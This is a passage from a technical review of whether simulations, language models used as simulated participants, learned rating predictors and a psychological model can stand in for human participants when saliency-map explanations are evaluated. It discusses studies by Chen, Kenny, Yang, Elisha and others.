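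SimEvals should therefore be better at ruling out methods than at identifying the best one. If an algorithm with plenty of training can't do the task with a certain map, most people probably can't either, unless they have knowledge of the world that the algorithm lacks. Chen and colleagues intend SimEvals for deciding which explanations to test on people. They also list three earlier simulations whose designers ran user studies, and only one matched the human results.

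### Language models as participants

A language model needs no training for the task, because a researcher can give it the participant's instructions. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tried this with 14 models that accept both text and images. They adapted five earlier studies of explanations and compared how people and the models ranked the conditions. The average rank correlation was 0.65, ranging from 0.51 for willingness to follow advice after a loan rejection to 0.76 for interest in a recommended film.

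The study closest to saliency maps asked people to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. They had either no AI help, an AI's answer with an importance score for each feature, or an AI's answer with two similar cases. People did best with the similar cases and worst with the importance scores. Kenny and colleagues gave the language models LIME scores as numbers, so the models had no heat map to interpret.

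On this task, all 14 models' rankings of the three conditions correlated positively with the human ranking, but only four matched it exactly. Half of all possible rankings of three conditions correlate positively with the human one. The 14 results also aren't independent, because every model was tested on adaptations of the same task and compared with the same human ranking.

Kenny and colleagues also ran a version in which the models identified people's professions from short biographies. They left it out of the main analysis because the models did so well without help that explanations could improve their answers only slightly. Photographs of everyday objects could easily cause the same problem. A researcher could avoid it by asking the language model to predict a classifier's mistakes, as Colin and colleagues asked people to do.

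A stand-in doesn't need to match people's scores to rank explanations correctly. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. Kenny and colleagues show that the model ranks explanations $i$ and $j$ correctly whenever

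$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

A computation can most easily rank two explanations correctly when people do much better with one than with the other, and Kenny and colleagues expect the most reliable rankings for explanations of very different types. Two attribution methods produce the same type of explanation, and people often do almost equally well with both. In the study by Kares and colleagues, people's estimates of a classifier's accuracy were only 3.2 points closer to the truth with Grad-CAM than with LIME. A computation would be sure to rank these two methods correctly only if its errors for them differed by less than 3.2 points.

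Current models may not be precise enough to stand in for participants when comparing saliency methods. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) compared simulated users with published data on how much people rely on an AI in different subject areas. The most accurate model misestimated how reliance changed between subject areas by 8.3 percentage points. The task involved no saliency maps, but this error is more than twice the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME.

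Agreement with participants also depends on how the researcher sets up the simulation. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), language models reproduced most of the conclusions of a study of written explanations, but the results varied with the model and with whether it had access to its earlier answers.

### Predicting what people will say

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict how people rate heat maps over photographs. They collected about 633,000 ratings from 24 people, covering explanations from 20 methods. A ready-made image encoder turns the photograph and its heat map into a list of numbers, and a small network turns these and the class label into a score. They tested the network on images and methods that were not in the training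 data, so it couldn't succeed by relying on how people had rated a method in that data.

However, the score predicts opinions. People said whether an explanation matched the one they would have given, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand. They also answered two questions about how much the explanation changed when the image did. None of these questions has a right answer that depends on the classifier. Ratings didn't reveal the differences in performance that Kares and colleagues found, so a score that predicted ratings perfectly could still miss such differences.

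### A model of the reader

Chen and colleagues leave out how people interpret an explanation, and language models may imitate this process without showing how it works. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) express the process as a formula. They assume that people expect a classifier to give the same answer they would, and revise that expectation if its saliency map looks more like the one they would have drawn for a different answer.

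Suppose that a classifier must have answered either $c$ or $c'$ for image $x$, and that a person sees the map $e$. Let $d_c$ be the map that people would draw to justify $c$. With two possible answers, the model of Yang and colleagues reduces to

$$\frac{P(c\mid e,x)}{P(c'\mid e,x)} = \frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)}\;\exp\!\big(\lambda\,[\,s(e,d_c)-s(e,d_{c'})\,]\big)$$

The first fraction on the right is what people believe before they see the map. The function $s$ is the cosine similarity of two maps, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap:

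$$s(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how strongly similarity affects belief, and is the only value Yang and colleagues had to fit. The exponential comes from Shepard's law of generalisation, a finding in psychology that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls off roughly exponentially as the two become less similar.

In one trial, the map changed people's prediction from "toaster" to the correct one, "quill". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people expect "toaster" at first, that the map's similarity to their drawings is 0.2 for "toaster" and 0.7 for "quill", and that $\lambda$ is 5. The odds of "toaster" fall from 4 to $4\times e^{-2.5}\approx 0.33$, so about 25% should still expect it.

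Yang and colleagues tested the model on 89 photographs, 59 of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given. Forty-one people did this without maps and 46 did it with maps. The answers given without maps provided the starting beliefs. Another 137 people drew the regions they considered important, 65 for the true label and 72 for the alternative. The table shows the share of correct predictions, calculated from the published regression results.

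| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People without maps | 86% | 33% |
| People with maps | 83% | 47% |
| Model's prediction for people with maps | 84% | 45% |

The model's predictions came within about two points of people's averages, without information about which photographs the classifier had got wrong. Across individual photographs, the rank correlation between its predictions and people's answers was 0.86.

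That correlation makes the model look better than it is, because the model starts from other people's answers to the same photographs. A fairer comparison is with the assumption that maps change nothing. Maps changed the share of correct predictions by eight percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17, so this assumption has a mean squared error of about $0.08^2+0.17^2=0.035$. The full model's error was lower by 0.014 (confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024), a reduction of roughly two fifths. Its typical error for a photograph was about 15 percentage points, compared with 19 for assuming no effect. This is a success, especially since maps made people's predictions worse on 33 of the 89 photographs, but the model isn't precise enough to replace an experiment on a particular image.

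The formula may also explain why localisation scores predict so little. A localisation score compares the map with one outline, whereas the formula depends on how much more the map resembles the drawing for one answer than the drawing for the other. If people would circle the face to justify either of two dog breeds, a map that highlights the face leaves their beliefs unchanged, however well it fits. Colin and colleagues found that every attribution method failed on kit foxes and red foxes, so those images would be a good test of this prediction.

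The evidence covers only one classifier and one attribution method, which averages smooth random masks much as RISE does. A map of scattered dots might affect readers in ways that cosine similarity doesn't capture. The instructions for the drawings also differed. For the true label, people enclosed the named object, but for the alternative they enclosed what they believed "the robot attended to", so some of the difference between the drawings may come from the wording.

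The model also doesn't save participants at first, since predicting the answers of 46 people took measurements from 178 others. The saving would come from reusing the drawings and starting beliefs to evaluate many attribution methods on the same photographs. Yang and colleagues suggest generating the drawings automatically, which would make the model much cheaper, but researchers would then also have to check whether the generated drawings can stand in for people's.

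### Measures built around a question

Elisha and colleagues distinguish two questions a user might want answered, "why this class?" and "why this class and not that one?" Either question can be about a single class, such as sports cars, or a group of classes, such as cars. They propose four masking tests, each of which averages a different change in the classifier's output.

| Example question | Measure | What raises the score after masking |
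|---|---|---|
| Why this class and not that one? | CCS | a larger lead for the predicted class when the map shows evidence for its rival |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | CGC | less confidence in "sports car", more in the other cars |
| Why a car? | PGS | less confidence in cars in general |
| Why a car and not a truck? | CGS | less confidence in cars, more in trucks |

Elisha and colleagues didn't test these measures on people, and they leave measures of usefulness for particular tasks to future work. The measures check whether a map answers the intended question about the classifier, but not whether the person asking understands the answer.

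CCS may not check even that. If $A$ is the predicted class and $B$ its rival, the score is the area under the curve of

$$f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the image without the top share $\alpha$ of a map that shows the evidence for $B$ over $A$. Suppose that the map marks only empty sky, and that the classifier ignores the sky. Removing it leaves the classifier as confident in $A$ as before, and the map gets a high score without having found any evidence for $B$.

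The results also give little sign that different methods suit different questions. On ImageNet, all four measures ranked the five methods tested on each classifier in the same order. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which Elisha and some of the same colleagues had developed earlier, came first on all four. It came only third on CDROP, an older measure of contrastive explanations. Elisha and colleagues take this as evidence against CDROP because the method's maps look focused, but sanity checks have discredited this kind of judgement by eye.

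The distinction between the questions is still useful for experiments with people. Participants could see either a contrastive map or an ordinary one and predict which of two similar classes the classifier chose. If contrastive maps helped them more, and this advantage was larger for maps with better scores, that would be some evidence that the measures reflect how useful the maps are.

### How far a successful check extends

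Computed substitutes have also had some success with a different visual task. In an experiment on single units in a network, Zimmermann and colleagues spent $12,000 showing people nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it weakly, then asking which of two new images would also excite it strongly. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) automated this experiment in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They replaced the people with a measure of perceptual similarity, which they used to choose the new image that most resembled one of the nine strongly exciting ones.

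Researchers compared the computation's choices with those of the original participants. For units in the early layers of a ResNet50, agreement reached 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker in later layers, which tend to respond to whole objects rather than edges and textures.

This success may not carry over to saliency maps. The task in that experiment is little more than choosing the most similar image, whereas someone reading a saliency map still has to work out what in the marked region mattered. A classifier's answer also depends on its later layers, where agreement was weaker.

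Klindt and colleagues sensibly limited the rest of their analysis to an early layer. But they also moved from a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on CIFAR-10, and from single units to combinations of units, for which they had no human choices to compare with. The agreement of 0.71 therefore applies only to the original setting.

A language model that matches human results on one task may not match them on another. Claude 4.8 Opus reproduced the human ranking perfectly in two of the studies that Kenny and colleagues adapted, including the one with importance scores. In a third study, about which explanations help people improve a model, its correlation with the human ranking was −0.5. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested ten language models on published psychology experiments and found that agreement varied with the effect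 and the design of the simulation.

A stand-in can also become unreliable when researchers design explanations to score well on it. Kazmierczak and colleagues propose using their score to build explanations that people find easier to interpret. Methods designed this way may produce maps unlike any that the 24 raters saw. Those maps could score high because of the scoring network's errors, just as methods trained on deletion scores can exploit a classifier's errors.

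A stand-in for people who read saliency maps therefore needs to be tested on saliency maps and on the task researchers want to use it for. The experiments by Colin and colleagues would be a demanding first test, because a stand-in would have to reproduce both Grad-CAM's large benefit on huskies and wolves and the failure of all six methods on foxes. Success would support using it in place of lay people who make similar predictions, but would provide almost no evidence about radiologists who check a diagnosis.
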